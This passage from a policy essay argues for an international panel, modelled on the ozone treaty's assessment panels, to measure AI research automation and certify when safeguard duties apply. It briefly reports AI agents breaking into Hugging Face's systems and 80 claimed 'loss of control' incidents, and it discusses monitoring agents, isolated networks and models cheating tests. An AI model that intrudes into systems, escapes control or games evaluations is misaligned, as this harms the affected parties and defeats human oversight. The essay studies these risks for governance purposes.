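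OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's access.

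He also quotes a rule that would cause trouble for a certifying panel. If an OpenAI researcher tells an evaluator from Apollo Research that AI systems now choose most of the team's experiments, Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, the evaluators may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. Readers of a report can allow for that gap, but a panel that has to answer yes or no needs a rule for deciding when a company refuses to confirm a claim.

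The methyl bromide committee's rules put the burden of proof on the government that wanted an exemption. An AI treaty could put it on the developer, by treating a company that withholds the decisive data as having crossed the threshold. That would be harsh on a company with a genuine security reason for withholding it, so the rule should apply only to the lighter duties.

### One panel for danger and another for safeguards

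Under the Montreal Protocol, experts assessed harm separately from what industry could do about it, and there is even more reason to do so under an AI treaty. A danger panel would measure research automation and judge what it might lead to. A safeguards panel would report which protections companies could put in place, how soon and at what cost.

The danger panel would start with weaker tools than the atmospheric scientists had. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to calculate the risks from advanced AI. Engineers estimate the risk from a nuclear plant by listing the ways it can fail, giving each step a probability and combining them. This method assumes that they can name most of the failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for a general-purpose system that people use in unpredictable settings. After a workshop with 22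 experts, Jackson and colleagues called for institutions to maintain and update risk models over time. A standing panel could do that, but its early reports would rely much more on judgement than on calculation.

Edward Parson's three conditions for a successful technology assessment help to show how each panel would fare with AI developers.

His first condition is a hard but focused problem. "How can a company supervise 30,000 research agents at once?" is about as narrow as the questions the solvents committee dealt with, while "How dangerous is automated research?" is much too broad. Other committees could work on isolated computer networks or on tests that models cannot cheat. These problems are hard enough that even the largest developers might want help.

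The second condition is shared expertise with opposing interests. Rival developers understand one another's methods well and would be glad to expose a false claim. But they would all gain from a high threshold and from a finding that strict safeguards are impractical, and the ozone committees were least able to catch errors that suited all their members. Companies that sell safeguards could supply some of the missing opposition. For example, Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, so it has a commercial reason to show that such monitoring works. The panel would need to watch that interest too, just as the solvents committee had to watch suppliers of new cleaning fluids.

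Developers don't meet the last condition, a moderate private stake, at least for research automation itself. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. That makes the stake larger than in gas turbines or solar cells, which Parson had already ruled out. No developer will volunteer its best methods to a committee that includes its competitors.

Companies are more likely to cooperate on safeguards. A company gains little by keeping secret a good method for logging its agents' actions, and it loses a good deal if a competitor's accident leads to tighter regulation of the whole industry. So the safeguards panel could work much as the ozone committees did, with company engineers as full members. The danger panel would need a legal right to enter companies and inspect their data.

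Even the safeguards panel might get only vague advice until governments adopt a first binding duty. Parson thought that regulation, more than anything else, had brought companies to the ozone panel, but the American agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic accept outside assessors is voluntary.

### How fast the panel would have to work

The London limits became binding 29 months after UNEP organised the first ozone panels. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, which is close to some recent estimates. The table applies that rate to several intervals.

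| Interval | Months | Doublings | A one-hour task becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research's first assignment at OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 2 hours |
| London meeting to binding limits | 8 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Guterres's deadline for a framework | 12 | 3 | 8 hours |
| First ozone panels to binding limits | 29 | about 7 | about 150 hours |
| Longest gap between ozone reviews | 48 | 12 | about 4,100 hours |

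In the time London's procedure took, AI systems would go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take almost four working weeks. Over a full four-year cycle, they would reach tasks that take about two working years.

This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. Growth could slow as computing power becomes scarce, or speed up as AI systems do more of the research. If each doubling took eight months, the London procedure would span fewer than four doublings and the four-year cycle would span six. Doubling the length of the tasks a system can do also doesn't make it twice as dangerous.

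The contrast with ozone holds under any reasonable change to the assumptions. The British environment secretary expected that, even under the 1987 limits, chlorine would less than double in fifty years. The ozone panels could spend two years on a report because the atmosphere would change little in that time.

A slow procedure can still work if it starts early enough. Let *L* be the number of months between the measurement and the start of the duty, and *D* the doubling time in months. Then:

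Trigger level = level at which the duty must be in force ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose governments want a safeguard in place by the time AI systems can do 160-hour tasks, about a month's work. If the panel takes three months to measure, decide and notify, it should trigger the duty at about 95 hours (160 ÷ 1.68). If it takes 29 months, as in London's case, the trigger would have to be about one hour. Few governments would accept a costly rule based on such an early sign, which is the main reason to agree on the duties in advance.

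A three-month procedure is plausible because METR took about that long over its autumn assessment of Anthropic. But three months is too short to involve hundreds of authors or hold the week-long meeting that gave the ozone reports much of their authority. A small team could publish measurements every quarter, and a much larger group could review the methods once a year and correct the threshold's definition if companies had learned to game it. The technology panel's annual updates were a rough equivalent under the ozone treaty.

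### Emergency reports

Quarterly measurements could still miss a sudden change, so the panel needs the right to report at any time. Parties to the Montreal Protocol received extra reports on methyl bromide in 1992 and on illegal CFC-11 after 2018, but governments had to request them both times. An AI panel should be able to report without a request when its estimate jumps, when a company cuts off an evaluator's access, or when AI systems escape their developers' control.

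The last of these can happen long before a model is on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was about to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the timing supports it.

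The panel would also need a way to decide which incidents warrant an emergency report. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If each had produced an emergency report, governments would soon have stopped reading them. The signatories of the Paris Declaration saw value in a common classification of incidents, and a panel could use one to reserve emergency reports for the most serious class.

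### Voting rules

A two-thirds vote with published dissents would suit a certifying panel better than full consensus, which would let one member block a finding. Bommasani admires the IPCC for reaching agreement by discussion instead of votes, and for describing the dissent that remains. That works for a long report, which can set out two opinions side by side, but a certifying panel has to give one answer by a deadline.

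Governments would need a rule for overturning the panel's findings, and the 1987 Protocol has a useful precedent. Its 50 per cent cut in CFCs was to take effect unless a large majority of the Parties decided otherwise. An AI treaty could likewise let a certified finding stand unless governments reject it within, say, 30 days.

Suppose the treaty used London's system of separate majorities, with the states that host leading developers in one group and all other states in another, and that only the United States and China were in the first. A majority in that group would require both countries. If new duties needed a majority in both groups, either country could veto them. But if rejecting a finding needed a majority in both groups, the United States could not cancel a finding against an American company unless China agreed. This would protect the panel well, but it might also keep both countries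 from signing. A more realistic version would let either country suspend a finding briefly and require it to publish its reasons.

### The case for a panel and the objections

Governments that want to act on research automation now depend on thresholds that companies write, interpret and can rewrite. A panel would give governments a definition that companies do not control. A fixed schedule would keep the subject under review as the technology changed. The safeguards panel might also improve the safeguards, as the ozone committees improved the substitutes for CFCs.

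In July, the UN panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. A threshold also helps with this problem, because governments that agree on one decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

The ozone record supports only a modest case for a standing panel, since the treaty's panels mostly sped up cuts that the main governments already wanted. An AI panel would probably do more to help willing governments act sooner than to persuade unwilling ones.

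A company or a state could hide automated research much more easily than a factory could hide CFC-11, because scientists can detect CFC-11 in the air. Embedded evaluators are a reasonable safeguard at companies that admit them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which would at least show what the company had let them check. But evaluators can't inspect a laboratory that nobody knows about. The best remaining check is on computing power, which is an imperfect guide to research automation.

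Refrigerator makers could replace CFC-12 with HFC-134a and go on selling refrigerators, but a company that has to give up automated research can only fall back on slower research. This is a strong objection to caps on automation, but a weaker one to requirements that let the research continue under supervision. A developer that moves its agents to an isolated network and has people approve the riskiest experiments still gets most of the benefit of automation. The panel would therefore be better suited to safeguards than to limits, and governments that want limits should expect far more resistance than the ozone treaty met.

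**Political capture.** Growers and their government put heavy pressure on the methyl bromide committee, and AI companies are richer than the growers were. Guterres warned in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. States can capture a panel too. Oweke argues that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and that they decline when they lose the balance between them. It would help to publish dissents, use evaluators the companies do not choose, and put the burden of proof on the company. The American methyl bromide exemptions shrank to almost nothing despite the pressure, but that took eleven years, which would be too slow for a panel on AI given the pace of progress.

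**Military value.** No country expected CFCs to help it win a war, but faster AI research could produce better weapons and cyberattacks. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. One reply is to exclude military programmes, as the organisers of the Barbados summit did. But the same models and researchers can serve civilian and military purposes, so a state could move its most advanced work into exempt military programmes. Another reply is that no army wants a system it cannot control. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of AI in war, so research automation would need a separate one.

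**Rivalry between states.** In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Days earlier, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Either country could refuse a threshold for fear that the other would cheat.

The ozone treaty dealt with reluctant states through trade restrictions and a fund. Leaders have now proposed versions of both for AI. President Macron wants market access to depend on accepting the Paris principles, and Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the fund's initial target is about $3 billion and that the Barbados declaration names no donors.

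Such incentives might well bring in countries that buy AI from abroad. They would have much less influence on the United States and China, which have their own developers and large home markets. The newspaper found no evidence that either government had committed to the Barbados appeal. A smaller first step would be for the two countries to test their own companies by a common method and exchange the results through their existing dialogue. Neither could be sure the other was reporting honestly, but both would at least be measuring the same thing.

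A panel does not need to wait for them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, so willing states could ask both companies to let a panel use the embedded evaluators' findings. The panel would have no authority over a Chinese laboratory or an American company that declined. But it could begin publishing quarterly figures, and governments would learn whether the measurements were good enough to base duties on.
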